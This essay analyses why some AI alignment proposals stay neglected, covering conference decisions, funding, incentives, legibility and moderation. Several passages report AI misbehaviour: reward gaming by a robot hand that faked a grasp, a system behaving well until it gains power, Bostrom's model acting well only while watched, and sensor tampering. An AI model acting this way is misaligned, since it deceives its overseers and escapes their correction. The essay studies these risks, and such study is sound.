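The argument begins with mistakes in how people reward AI. Developers once trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, and it learned to hold its claw between the ball and the camera so it only appeared to grasp the ball. A system that knows it is in training could exploit such mistakes deliberately. It may also learn goals that apply outside the situations it was trained on. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions in English, also followed them in French. That was harmless,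 but a more capable system might acquire a broad goal that nobody intended. Power helps with most broad goals, so the system would have a reason to seek it, and to behave well until it had enough.

The 2023 meeting of ICML, one of the top machine-learning conferences, rejected the paper. According to the blog essay *Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap*, the reviewers liked it, but the chair overruled them because it was "too speculative". *Richard Ngo submits rationalist mythology as ICML conference paper*, a thread on a forum devoted to mocking Ngo's circle, quotes his account on Twitter that the conference accepted position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new results, but called this one "unpublishable" without more "objectively established technical work". One commenter in the thread wrote that if such ideas ever entered mainstream machine learning, something would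 be seriously wrong with the field's institutions, because gatekeepers are "supposed to keep the barbarians out".

The public accounts of the chair's reasons are second-hand and come from people who thought the decision wrong or enjoyed it. If they are accurate, the chair applied only half of the conference's standard. As quoted in the thread, the standard told reviewers to judge results by how well they had been established "and/or" by their potential impact, so a speculative paper on an important subject could have qualified.

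The following year another top conference, ICLR, accepted the paper, which appears in its proceedings as Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. A commenter on the original report, apparently Ngo, wrote that it was, to their knowledge, the first high-level case for misalignment as a threat to humanity's survival to get into a major machine-learning conference. The commenter mentioned one partial precedent, a paper by Lauro Langosco and colleagues on AIs that learn the wrong goal, which ICML had already accepted. In one of their experiments, they trained an AI on a game in which the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the AI often ran to the right anyway. So ICML was willing to publish on the subject when the paper contained a demonstration.

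Between the two decisions on Ngo's paper, researchers had more time with GPT-4, which appeared in March 2023. That May, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of several AI companies signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. ICML also introduced a separate track for position papers at its 2024 meeting. The paper's central argument had changed much less than the circumstances, which suggests that events and famous supporters made it more respectable. But chance may also have played a part, as it did when two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers.

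Readers had good reasons to find the argument incomplete. One reader of the 2022 report, who agreed with it, warned Ngo that sceptics would find the sections on large-scale goals "the least well-argued". *Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap* makes the same criticism in more detail. A good father wants some money to look after his children, but not unlimited money. Similarly, an AI with modest goals would seek only modest power, and the paper does not explain why an AI's goals should be broad enough to threaten civilisation. The essay nevertheless concludes that the paper deserved a serious academic discussion. A conference can publish an argument without endorsing it, and publication helps readers identify what the argument is missing.

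By the end of 2026 the concern was no longer marginal. Ngo and colleagues had revised the paper to include more direct evidence from existing models, and the leading AI companies employed people to look for the behaviour it describes.

### What went with uptake

The seven cases can be compared on the features that people most often mention when they explain a proposal's success:

| Proposal | Results on large language models | Advocates inside a leading AI company | Cheap to test | Uptake at the end of 2026 |
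|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | no | no | no | low |
| Brain-like AGI safety | no | no | no | low |
| Self-other overlap | yes | no | yes | low |
| Singular learning theory | mostly on small models | no | partly | partial |
| Mechanistic interpretability | yes | yes | partly | high |
| Stories about well-behaved AIs | yes | yes | yes | high |
| Concern about catastrophe | only later | yes | no | high |

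Results on real models seem to help a method spread, but self-other overlap had such results, was easy to test, and still did not spread. The effect of argument quality is harder to judge. Agent foundations has the most rigorous arguments, some of which are proofs, but has remained small. ICLR accepted the case for worrying about catastrophe even though it had an acknowledged gap.

Having advocates inside a leading company is the only feature in the table that matches high uptake in every case. This is weaker evidence that advocates increase uptake than it looks, because hiring them is itself a form of uptake. A company may also hire them because the idea is good, in which case the idea would have done well anyway. Mechanistic interpretability is the best evidence that a sponsor makes a difference, because Anthropic committed to the work years before the most impressive results. But ICML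 did not accept Ngo's paper, even though he worked at OpenAI.

The match could easily be a coincidence. If inside advocates were assigned at random to three of the seven proposals, those would be the three with high uptake one time in 35. With four such features, including the quality of the arguments, the chance that at least one would match is about 11 per cent. The real uncertainty is greater, because some entries in the table are debatable and anyone filling it in already knows what happened to each proposal.

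A better test would start with proposals whose fate is still unknown. The *Shallow review* appears every year and lists agendas that are no longer active. Someone could record whether every small agenda in the 2025 edition has inside advocates, tests that need few resources, or results on real models, then check in a few years which agendas have grown.

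## Do incentives and measurable progress explain the neglect better?

A proposal can attract little funding or research even if everyone who matters has read and understood it, and we can explain this without appealing to a paradigm. Grant-makers may want to see output before they renew a grant, companies may prefer theories that suit their plans, and people who expect very capable AI within a few years may choose projects they can finish in time.

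### Alice, Bob and the next grant

*The Field of AI Alignment*, which Wentworth published in December 2024 as a postmortem on the field, describes two imaginary newcomers on short grants. Alice looks for a way to make an AI report what it knows, even when it could fool the people checking it. Bob works on debate, in which two models argue opposite sides of a question. After a few months Alice understands why her problem is hard, realises that she has made no progress, and moves into policy work. Bob has some small experiments to show, and he and his funders believe he is making progress, so he carries on. Nobody knows whether Bob has made a catastrophe less likely, because that is very hard to measure.

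Some invented numbers show how strong this effect could be. Suppose that 1,000 projects with visible output and 1,000 without it start at the same time. Funders renew 80 per cent of the first kind in each round and 30 per cent of the second. After one round 800 and 300 are left, and after four rounds 410 and 8. The ratio is

(0.8 / 0.3)⁴ ≈ 50,

although no funder set out to discourage hard problems.

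The result depends on what newcomers do. If 100 new projects of each kind start in every round, the totals settle at 100/(1 − 0.8) = 500 and 100/(1 − 0.3) ≈ 143, a ratio of only 3.5 to 1. The imbalance keeps growing only if newcomers copy the projects that have survived. Many probably do, since people often learn alignment research by joining an established researcher's project for a few months.

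Unlike Akerlof and Michaillat's evaluators, who favoured their own side, the funders in this model have no side and only have to reward the progress they can see. The model also doesn't require Bob's work to be worse than Alice's. Wentworth grants that the easy problems might be the right ones to work on, though he doesn't believe they are.

### Convenient theories and flinching

Wentworth illustrates his second mechanism with "Sam", who runs an AI company, wants to build artificial general intelligence first, and needs a safety strategy. Sam meets two thinkers. One believes alignment is so difficult that nobody should be racing. The other's views can be stretched to support racing, so Sam adopts them, and an even more convenient version spreads through the company. Whether Sam is cynical or sincere, the company ends up with a theory that lets it do what it already wanted to do.

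This differs from exclusion by a paradigm because Sam may understand the rejected theory well. Better explanations or a fairer journal would not help the theory's author.

Wentworth's third mechanism is psychological. Carol works on Alice's problem and notices that an AI might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, which would remove the feedback they need to correct mistakes. For a few seconds she wonders whether anyone could manage without trustworthy sensors. She sees no way to begin, flinches, and returns to something easier. Afterwards she may say that the full problem is impossible without a simplifying assumption, or that future AIs will solve the rest. Most often she doesn't think about it at all, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

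Wentworth thinks people with roughly the ability and training of a postdoctoral physicist are less likely to flinch from hard problems, because they can see where to start. He thinks the field attracts too few of them because it recruits through university effective altruism clubs, and he wants them to form a mostly separate community. This community would resemble the protected schools in Chang's tolerant pluralism, but Wentworth wants it separate because he thinks the present field would discourage its members.

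In LessWrong's later review of posts from 2024, one reviewer gave the postmortem −4 points, arguing that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation by tractability. A project that is ten times as valuable but fifty times less likely to succeed is a worse choice than the easier one. The reviewer also repeated researcher Leo Gao's point that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, and that a few people do good work anyway. If so, weak alignment research needs no special explanation. The reviewer particularly disliked the "armchair psychologizing" about why opponents disagree, and said Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of people in the MATS training programme.

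The objection to Wentworth's psychological explanation is sound. He claims that someone argued out of one rationalisation will promptly find another, but then nothing a researcher says in defence of their work could count against his theory. He apologised for being unfair and linked to posts that argue in detail that most of the field is streetlighting, but in the postmortem he assumes it. His evidence for flinching is mostly personal impressions, plus a second-hand report that people at a puzzle-solving workshop did the same.

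The selection model holds up better against these criticisms because it doesn't depend on guesses about anyone's motives. Tractability is a good reason to choose a project, but people usually estimate it from early progress, which is also what gets grants renewed. A funder may conclude that a problem is hopeless when the few people who tried it had only a few months each. Even the hostile reviewer agreed that companies have incentives to believe alignment is easy. Another reviewer gave the post +4 and found the account of flinching insightful, but thought researchers can also do great work by following their curiosity, without trying to solve the whole problem directly.

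### Safety research that improved the product

Richard Ngo, who worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI and now favours agent foundations, thinks incentives changed what people mean by alignment research. His *What just happened?* (2026) traces the rise of what he calls "pragmatic alignment". Its followers accept almost any argument that a piece of work will have good consequences, and almost never object in public when somebody misuses such an argument.

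In his history, researchers began training models on human feedback as a first step towards supervising much more capable systems. They needed models that could hold a useful conversation, which became a reason to build bigger ones. At OpenAI, some of them worked on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, partly because looking things up might make it more honest. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, where he helped start its first large language model in 2020 and then led work on a version trained with human feedback. Anthropic had to build a general language assistant before it could use one as a laboratory for alignment, as its first paper proposed.

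Training on human feedback was commercially valuable. OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of a 175-billion-parameter model without it. The alignment researcher Beth Barnes thinks the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the smaller model had learned to please the same kind of people who judged it. Still, a company will support a safety method that makes people prefer a small model to one more than a hundred times its size.

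Research that improves no product has to get funding on safety grounds alone. Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, gives an example in a comment under Ngo's history. At a retreat in early 2023, the group discussed several ways to make language models more capable, including giving them space to write out their reasoning. It published none of this and continued working on a theory of agents made up of other agents. Kulveit says the group then had trouble keeping staff and raising money, and might have become larger and better known if it had pursued those ideas. In Kulveit's words, "you get ~zero credit for steps not taken". The group's funding has improved since the beginning of 2026. Nobody can check what would have happened otherwise, and outsiders usually can't tell whether a researcher turned down a company job or was never offered one.

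Imitation may add to the effect. Another commenter thinks that many junior researchers took up AI control because a respected researcher worked on it, without understanding that researcher's reasons. Small grants and short training programmes led them to start experiments almost at once, although several weeks of reading first might have produced better projects. If this is right, some researchers neglect alternatives because they never had time to compare them.

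The cryptography pioneer Wei Dai, a long-standing member of LessWrong, objected to an earlier part of Ngo's argument, which blamed Open Philanthropy for giving MIRI too little money. Dai said that people in general, including those at MIRI, are bad at strategy. He argued that MIRI had planned for years to build a self-improving friendly AI with a small team, so a larger grant in 2016 would have funded an attempt to do so. Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016, and said it would have failed harmlessly because its first step was to solve agent foundations. Whoever is right about 2016, a group free of commercial incentives can still have poor judgement, so showing that money distorted the majority's choices does not show that the minority was right.

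Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, defends the step-by-step approach as good science. If researchers had studied debate before simple training on human feedback, they could not have told whether debate was helping or whether the human labels accounted for all of the improvement. Marks also thinks that practical applications separate real insights from illusory ones, and that Ngo is too confident in his ability to recognise progress by argument. Many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment failures, so any successful alignment research would probably make products better. A commercial benefit to the company is therefore no evidence that the work was bad for safety.

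Ngo answered that asking only whether a method works reveals very little, and that scientists often learn more by studying whatever puzzles them. He recommended Feyerabend's *Against Method* to Marks, so he evidently sees no conflict between blaming incentives and blaming a narrow idea of science.

His history gives good reason to think that commercial value helped some kinds of alignment research grow. It is weaker evidence about motives, because he relies partly on memory and deliberately does not take people's stated reasons at face value. After publication, he withdrew a claim about Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, when new evidence appeared. He also admits he cannot reliably say how things would have gone without this work. One reader offered a simpler explanation for the outcome, that making AI more capable was much easier than aligning it.

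### The head start of present methods

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind plan for AI that developers build roughly as they do now. One of their reasons is that any other approach would have to overcome a large head start in skills and capital. Thousands of engineers know how to train large neural networks, and companies have already paid for the data centres. A rival approach might be better in principle and still lose, because its first versions would have to compete with systems that have had years of investment.

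Incentives and measurable progress explain why companies pass over safety proposals that need a new kind of AI, without assuming that anyone has misjudged the proposals. Kuhn compared changing paradigms to retooling a factory, which is almost literally what these companies would have to do. But the argument can be self-fulfilling, because an alternative will stay behind if every funder rejects it for being behind. Neural networks did eventually overtake better-funded methods, but it took decades.

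The head start is a much weaker argument against proposals that work with existing models, such as self-other overlap, which needs only a little extra training. Ngo thinks people have also misjudged which theoretical work it counts against. When Paul Christiano argued for working on AI built by familiar methods, he contrasted this with waiting for a deeper understanding of intelligence. Ngo points to a third possibility, in which companies build an AI without understanding intelligence and researchers then use a theory of intelligence to align it. A theorist who wants to do this can accept everything Shah and colleagues say about how AI will be built.

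### Who pays, and who can apply

The best recent list of funders is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. Its figures cover policy and training programmes as well as technical research:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Takes general applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | no |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million | no |
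| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | no |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | no |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million | no |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | yes |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $45 million | yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15 million | $40 million | no |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | no |
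| Four smaller funders together | about $7 million | about $33 million | yes |

The expected total for 2026 is about $1.85 billion. Funding has become less concentrated since 2025, when Coefficient Giving provided about 72 per cent, but it still accounts for 54 per cent of the 2026 total. These figures are rough because Manifund counts some money twice when one funder gives it to another, and the list leaves out what AI companies spend on their own research.

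There are fewer donors than funds. Coefficient Giving's money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz also supplied $29 million of the $63 million the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and the investor Jaan Tallinn supplied the other $34 million. Both men are also funding Lightcone Commons.

Funders that accept general applications expect to give about $142 million in 2026, or 8 per cent of the total. Most of the larger funders look for projects themselves. Macroscopic, for instance, does not answer most of the proposals it receives. Coefficient Giving does have open calls on particular subjects and has invited founders to propose new safety organisations. But someone with an unusual idea and no contacts can send an ordinary application only to funders that provide a small share of the money. This may be the simplest explanation for why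 some proposals have never been read.

According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone. (Manifund's higher figure for 2025 is the sum of two of its public grant lists.) If a shortage of money kept small agendas small, many of them should start to grow in 2027. If they don't, the more likely causes are a shortage of people able to do the work, or funders' opinion of it.

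At least one large grant has gone to theory. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a plan to use AI for much of the work in both alignment theory and experiments. The grant is at the top of the range that Manifund gives for Coefficient Giving, so the biggest funder does not reject theory as such. But Resolution argues that theoretical work now offers more ways to check an answer than experiments aimed at raising a score. That makes this kind of theory attractive to a funder who wants measurable progress, and it gives the funder little reason to support a theory whose claims nobody can check yet.

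Employment is less concentrated than funding. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counted about 600 full-time technical staff in 67 active organisations. The UK AI Security Institute had 50, Anthropic 40, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. The three companies together employed about 14 per cent of these staff. Three groups in agent foundations employed eight people in total, or just over 1 per cent.

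The companies' numbers are probably too low, because they are estimates from published work and staff pages, and one reader put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. The total also depends on whether it includes training that companies would do anyway to improve their products. By any count the field is small. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, compares AI companies' investment in safety staff to a rounding error beside what they spend on making AI more powerful. With so few people, many reasonable ideas will have nobody working on them even if no one has rejected them.

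The number of technical staff had been growing by about 21 per cent a year, much more slowly than funding is growing now. Established groups can absorb large grants by hiring, but an idea with one advocate cannot grow this way until someone else has learned it.

### What a deadline does to slow ideas

Google DeepMind and Coefficient Giving both plan for the possibility that very powerful AI will arrive soon. A funder who expects this should discount any project that takes a long time, however good it is.

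Suppose there is a 15 per cent chance each year that AI becomes so capable that research finished afterwards comes too late. A two-year project then has a 0.85² ≈ 72 per cent chance of finishing in time, and a ten-year project has a 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 20 per cent chance. The ten-year project would have to be almost four times as valuable to be worth choosing over the two-year one. If the yearly chance is 5 per cent, the projects have a 90 and a 60 per cent chance of finishing in time, and the ten-year project needs to be one and a half times as valuable. Both yearly chances are invented, but two funders who agree about a theory's merits can disagree in this way about funding it, because they have different expectations of how soon AI companies will build such capable systems.

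Forecasts of this kind can be badly wrong. Ngo recalls that in 2019 Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, argued that artificial general intelligence was about six years away. Leike was right that progress would be faster than most colleagues expected, but Ngo says he also expected such AI to exist by now. A funder who relied on that forecast in 2019 would have been right to think that time was shorter than it looked, but would have turned down a seven-year project that could have finished in 2026.

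There are two reasons to support some slow projects anyway. First, a large field has enough people for both fast and slow projects, and the thousandth person on the fast projects will add less than the tenth person on a slow one. Second, AI may make slow work faster. If Resolution is right that current models can make real progress on theoretical work, a project that once needed ten years may need only two, and a deadline is no longer a good reason to turn it down. This speedup would help mathematical work more than proposals that depend on a kind of AI nobody has built.

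### Wrong, unfinished or short of money

People who attribute neglect to paradigms or incentives sometimes overlook the most ordinary explanation, that the proposal is bad. Kuhn thought most new theories are wrong, and there is no reason to expect alignment proposals to do better. The field could still be rejecting a large share of its good ideas.

If reviewers received 1,000 unconventional proposals, of which 50 were good, and rejected half of the good ones and nine-tenths of the others, they would turn down 25 good proposals and 855 bad ones. Only about 3 per cent of the rejected proposals would be good. A critic could truthfully say that reviewers miss half of the good ideas, and a reviewer could truthfully reply that 97 per cent of rejections are correct. They may seem to disagree about the facts, but the first figure is a share of the good proposals and the second is a share of the rejected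 ones.

The 3 per cent is the relevant figure for someone whose proposal was rejected. Without other evidence, the rejection should make them less confident in the idea. The missing half matters more to a funder deciding how to run a programme, especially if one good idea could be worth a great deal.

Many proposals cannot yet be judged right or wrong because their authors have not worked them out, sometimes for lack of money. A small grant to run a first test or write out the argument would help separate unfinished ideas from hopeless ones. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, now offers grants of up to $20,000 and decides in five days on average.

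Good proposals also lose to other good proposals. In a round that closed in July 2026, a new scheme called grantmaking.ai received 581 applications and funded 33, with an average of about $30,000 each. Reviewers had endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed applications got nothing from that round. Reviewers or staff screened out another 143. These figures do not show who deserved money, but a rejection is probably not always a judgement on the applicant's ideas.

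### Tests that could separate the explanations

Several of these causes can operate at once, and they often have the same result. An agent foundations researcher without a grant may have no visible results, have no product to offer, need ten years for the work, and be wrong. But the explanations have different implications for what would happen if conditions changed.

We can compare these explanations by looking at what happens after a method produces a strong experimental result. If funders mainly reward visible output, the result should bring in money and people. Self-other overlap is hard for this theory to explain, because it had striking results on current models but stayed small, though its critics could say the results came from too narrow a test. If companies mainly adopt what suits them, a strong result will help only when the method also fits their systems and plans.

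Another test is whether evaluators outside the companies choose different projects. This is now easier to study because Lightcone Commons relies on fifteen evaluators, including Ngo, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who have all criticised mainstream alignment work. By 1 November it had not published a list of its first grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also uses outside evaluators, recommended a grant to Wentworth in September 2026. It withdrew the recommendation in October because of his public statements, which it called contrary to its values, so the case is little evidence of how funders judge his research. If Lightcone Commons' evaluators fund much the same projects as Coefficient Giving, incentives inside the companies will look less important. If they choose very different projects, that will show that taste matters, though it won't establish whose taste is better.

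The table sets out these predictions, with exclusion by a paradigm for comparison.

| Explanation | Would a strong result on current models end the neglect? | Would funders outside the companies choose differently? | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared paradigm | Not at first, if it conflicted with what judges had learned to expect | Only if their evaluators had a different training | Most researchers learned deep learning first, but they dispute the fundamentals of alignment |
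| Selection for visible output | Yes | Only if they renewed projects that had little to show | Fits agent foundations; self-other overlap had results and stayed small |
| Commercial convenience | Only if the method suited a company's products and plans | Yes | Training on human feedback improved products and spread; Coefficient Giving has also made a very large grant partly for theory |
| Flinching from hard problems | Yes, if it showed people where to start | Only if they found people who could see a way in | Mostly personal impressions |
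| The head start of present methods | For a new kind of AI, only if the gain repaid the cost of switching | A little, but they could not pay to build a full competitor | The head start is real, but matters less for methods that work on existing models |
| Short timelines | Yes, if the rest of the work could also finish in time | Only if they expected to have longer | Google DeepMind and Coefficient Giving both plan for the possibility that powerful AI comes soon |
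| The proposal is wrong or unfinished | Yes, but a wrong proposal is unlikely to produce one | No, apart from small grants to finish the work | Nobody has re-examined a representative sample of rejected proposals |

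## When nobody can follow a framework, how should it be judged?

Reviewers sometimes reject a framework without finding a mistake in it, because they cannot work out what it claims. Its author may reply that good ideas can be illegible to the people who judge them. But "illegible" has two senses in this debate. A safety problem is illegible if the people who decide whether to release an AI system cannot see it or do not understand why it matters. A framework is illegible if reviewers cannot assess it. The best-known argument about illegibility concerns problems, and it supports illegible frameworks less than their proponents might hope.

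### Problems that decision-makers cannot see

Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, assumes that company leaders and governments will hold back an AI system while they can see that it has a serious unsolved problem. Most companies, for example, would not release a model that helped people build biological weapons on request. Solving such a problem removes a reason to wait. If other serious problems remain that leaders cannot see, they will release the system sooner, and researchers will have less time to solve those problems.

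Suppose leaders can see one problem, which researchers will solve in five years, but cannot see another, which will take eight. They release the system after five years, three years too early. If more researchers join and solve the visible problem in three years, the leaders release the system five years too early. If those researchers instead get leaders to notice the hidden problem, the leaders wait eight years. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems may be worth little or even do harm, and that making a hidden problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

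Dai had this thought after feeling uneasy about the philosopher Joe Carlsmith joining Anthropic, even though Dai had long wanted more philosophers to work on alignment. A commenter pointed out that Carlsmith could make hidden problems legible to Anthropic's staff, and Dai agreed.

Several commenters doubted that leaders would wait even for a problem they could see. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Dai answered a similar objection by restricting the argument to problems that would delay a release. The logic then holds, but the conclusion is weaker, because if few problems would delay a release, solving most of the visible ones does no harm.

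Another objection, which Dai attributes to Paul Christiano, is that researchers may have to solve legible problems to learn how to solve obscure ones. Aligning current models might teach researchers skills they need for much stronger models. One commenter distrusted any argument that opposes plainly useful work on the grounds that other people will respond badly to it. The commenter's more direct worry was that the methods people use on visible problems make the hidden ones worse, and the main example given was training on human feedback.

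The original post contains no example of an illegible problem. Dai explained that most readers would not understand one or would decide it was not a real problem. A sceptical reader suspected that many neglected problems are neglected for good reason. Dai then published a list of problems they had tried to make legible over the years, and said that some had become more so. At least one older case suggests that illegible problems exist. Bostrom described a system that behaves well only while it is weak and watched. Nobody could demonstrate one in 2014, but companies now take the possibility seriously.

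Legibility also depends on the audience. Some safety researchers find it obvious that people could gradually lose power as AI takes over more of society's work, while others think this would not matter much if the AI were aligned. Anyone who calls a problem illegible therefore needs to say who fails to see it.

Dai advises people who see a hidden problem to make others see it. This advice makes the person who sees the problem responsible for explaining it, and gives reviewers no reason to accept a framework they cannot follow.

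### Williams's model of closure

Andy Williams, who proposed decentralized collective intelligence, puts more of the responsibility on reviewers. Williams describes cognitive, institutional, social and infrastructural filters that together shut out unfamiliar proposals. *Discovering Our Blind Spots and Cognitive Biases in AI Research and Alignment*, a companion paper, traces most of this filtering to evolution. People evolved to fit in with their group more than to find the truth, so they favour information the group already accepts. Experts dismiss challenges that threaten their status, and journals and funders prefer research that fits the dominant view. Infrastructural filters presumably include a forum's voting system, which can bury a post before many people have seen it.

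The model gives the filters weights. In the simplest form such a model could take, the degree of closure would be

C = w₁a + w₂b + w₃c + w₄d,

where a, b, c and d are the strengths of the four filters and w₁ to w₄ say how much each one matters. Williams supports the model with theoretical and empirical sources. One of these is a meta-analysis in which an AI system looked for patterns in how people had rejected or ignored decentralized collective intelligence.

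The history of one framework is not enough to estimate the weights. If the framework faced all four filters and got nowhere, a model in which only funding matters fits its history as well as a model in which only votes matter. To estimate the weights, a researcher would need many proposals by different authors, including some that succeeded, and an independent judgement of how good each one was. Without these, the researcher could not separate the effect of the filters from the effect of a weak argument or an unclear text.

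The AI system's analysis could still be useful for the narrower task of sorting replies by the reasons they give. A language model can quickly sort a few hundred replies, and other people can check the results. This might show, for example, that most replies objected to the format and hardly any to the content. But it would not show that the objections were mistaken, and it cannot help where nobody replied.

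In comments on LessWrong, Williams makes a stronger case for relying on AI. Williams argues that if a user doesn't steer ChatGPT, its conclusions resemble what experts would infer if they had time to combine as much research. Williams asked repeatedly, in separate conversations and with different models, and tried to disprove the answers even when they were favourable. These precautions are sensible, but models that learned from similar text and were trained to please users are likely to make similar mistakes, so ten matching answers are much weaker evidence than ten independent opinions.

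Williams complains that the expert consensus cannot recognise frameworks like this one. If ChatGPT reflects that consensus, its approval of the framework shows that the consensus can recognise it. Otherwise, its approval cannot stand in for that of experts.

An experiment in the companion paper adds to the doubt. Williams gave Claude and Gemini scenarios containing uncommon errors of reasoning. Both models spotted the standard errors but missed the rare ones, and when Williams told them what they had missed, they mostly refined their earlier answers. Williams concluded that AI models share the blind spots of mainstream researchers. The result is hard to interpret, since Williams chose which insights counted as rare and reported no comparison with people. But if the conclusion is right, it is a reason not to trust an AI system's verdict on why mainstream researchers rejected something.

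*Epistemic Closure and Falsifiability in AI-Mediated Self-Referential Systems* (2026), a preprint about frameworks that people develop in conversation with AI, describes the general danger. The AI makes the framework more coherent and then serves as its outside assessor, so creating and checking become the same activity. This can happen even to an author who doesn't want to protect the framework from criticism.

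### Could a rejection count against the model?

Williams's model predicts that reviewers will reject or ignore frameworks like decentralized collective intelligence. But Williams also treats acceptance as support, presenting the "development and acceptance" of the paper on closure as a case study for its central claim that people can overcome closure only by modelling the filters that cause it. If every response from reviewers confirms the model, their responses cannot test it.

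A rejection would support the model only if it were more likely from closed-minded reviewers than from fair ones. Suppose closed-minded reviewers would reject 99 per cent of such frameworks, and fair ones would reject 95 per cent because most new frameworks are wrong or unfinished. Someone who thought the reviewers had a 20 per cent chance of being closed-minded should raise that estimate to only about 21 per cent after a rejection. More rejections would add little if later reviewers read the same draft and had the same trouble following it.

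Williams explains the lack of better evidence by arguing that if a field systematically excludes certain views, we should not expect to find a record of their suppression. This is partly right, since rejected ideas often leave little trace. But a field that had excluded nothing of value would have no such record either. Researchers have also found other ways to gather evidence, such as the randomised study of novelty in grant proposals.

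A similar experiment could test the closure model. Researchers would write up a set of correct results and a set of mistaken ones, each in both familiar and unfamiliar vocabulary, and randomly assign the versions to reviewers. If Williams is right, reviewers should miss many more of the correct results when they are written in unfamiliar vocabulary, even with plenty of time to read them. If reviewers recognized just as many in either vocabulary, that would be evidence against the model.

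### What reviewers have to read

The largest preprint server, arXiv, lets scientists post papers before peer review and relies on volunteer moderators to check them. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The later batch generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. Submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in the same two years. In *Epistemic Destabilization*, Singh uses the term "epistemic inflation" for a supply of claims that exceeds what people can verify.

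The arXiv server has responded with a series of restrictions. In autumn 2025 it stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review at a journal or conference, The Decoder reported. According to 404 Media, arXiv regarded this mainly as stricter enforcement of old rules. By July 2026, authors who submitted unchecked AI output, such as references to nonexistent papers, risked a year's suspension, CERN Courier (2026) reported. Since 1 October, nobody may submit more than two papers a month or have more than three under consideration at once, and rejected papers count towards the limit.

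These rules aim to reduce the moderators' workload, but they do not affect all kinds of work equally. Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, found that AI-written text was more common in review papers than in other papers. But there were so many more of the other papers that they included almost six times as many AI-written papers as the reviews did. The rule on reviews could cut the Computers and Society section by half. The rule on position papers is likely to hurt people with unconventional safety proposals, because they often have an argument but no results yet. They used to be able to post a position paper without first getting it accepted by a journal or conference.

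SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, went further. Its director, Cohen (2026), writes that for about three months from November 2025 it turned away papers on AI, including theories about the future of AI, with exceptions for some empirical studies of AI in society. Cohen wanted to reduce the moderators' workload and encourage authors to distribute such work elsewhere.

The forums have had the same trouble. *Wholly AI-generated posts should not be allowed*, a complaint on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes days with 15 to 20 posts, mostly by new users and with long, vague titles. Its author wanted to give newcomers a chance but found that most of these posts were entirely AI-generated. The forum had asked people to disclose their use of AI, but some disclosed it needlessly, while others posted generated text and claimed to have edited it substantially. In July 2026 the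 EA Forum (2026) announced that it would try labelling posts automatically, using a score from Pangram's detection software.

LessWrong does not let first-time writers use any AI-written text, though it has allowed established users to use AI as an assistant. Length and fluency used to be weak evidence that a post was worth opening, because they showed that somebody had spent days on it, but now such a post may have taken only a prompt. The ban restores some of that evidence, but it disadvantages newcomers who have good ideas and write poorly. Williams, for example, used ChatGPT to make posts more readable, which a first-time writer on LessWrong may no longer do.

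Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv's limit ties the pace of science to the time volunteers can spare, when researchers with AI tools can go from a question to a result in days. Jones (2026), in *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?*, reports that the limit has sharpened the debate about protecting the quality of the literature. Avasthi's essay is itself a good argument against judging work only by how much of it an AI wrote, because its objection deserves an answer even though Claude organised the essay from Avasthi's complaints and Avasthi then revised it.

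### The price of a second reading

*Language is not a compression algorithm for anxiety*, a post on LessWrong, argues that missing an insight about alignment could lead to human extinction, while reading a few dead ends wastes only a little time. The argument is persuasive if there are only a few, but forums and journals have to deal with hundreds.

Suppose a forum receives 1,000 submissions, of which 5 are valuable. A quick screen passes 80 per cent of the valuable ones and 5 per cent of the rest. About 54 submissions pass, 4 of them valuable, and the fifth valuable submission is among the 946 or so rejected.

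Suppose also that the screen takes 15 minutes per submission. Each one that passes gets a careful five-hour reading, which always recognises a valuable idea. The forum can stop there or give some of the rejected submissions a second chance:

| Who reads what | Total hours | Valuable ideas found, on average | Hours per valuable idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first round | 519 | 4 | 130 |
| A second screener with different blind spots rereads all 946 rejections | 477 | 0.8 | 596 |
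| A second screener with similar blind spots rereads all 946 | 474 | 0.2 | about 2,400 |
| A second screener with different blind spots rereads only the 100 that the first was unsure about | 52 | 0.4 | 130 |

The third row assumes that the second screener recognises only a fifth of the good ideas that the first one missed. The last row assumes a 50% chance that the lost idea is among the 100 doubtful cases.

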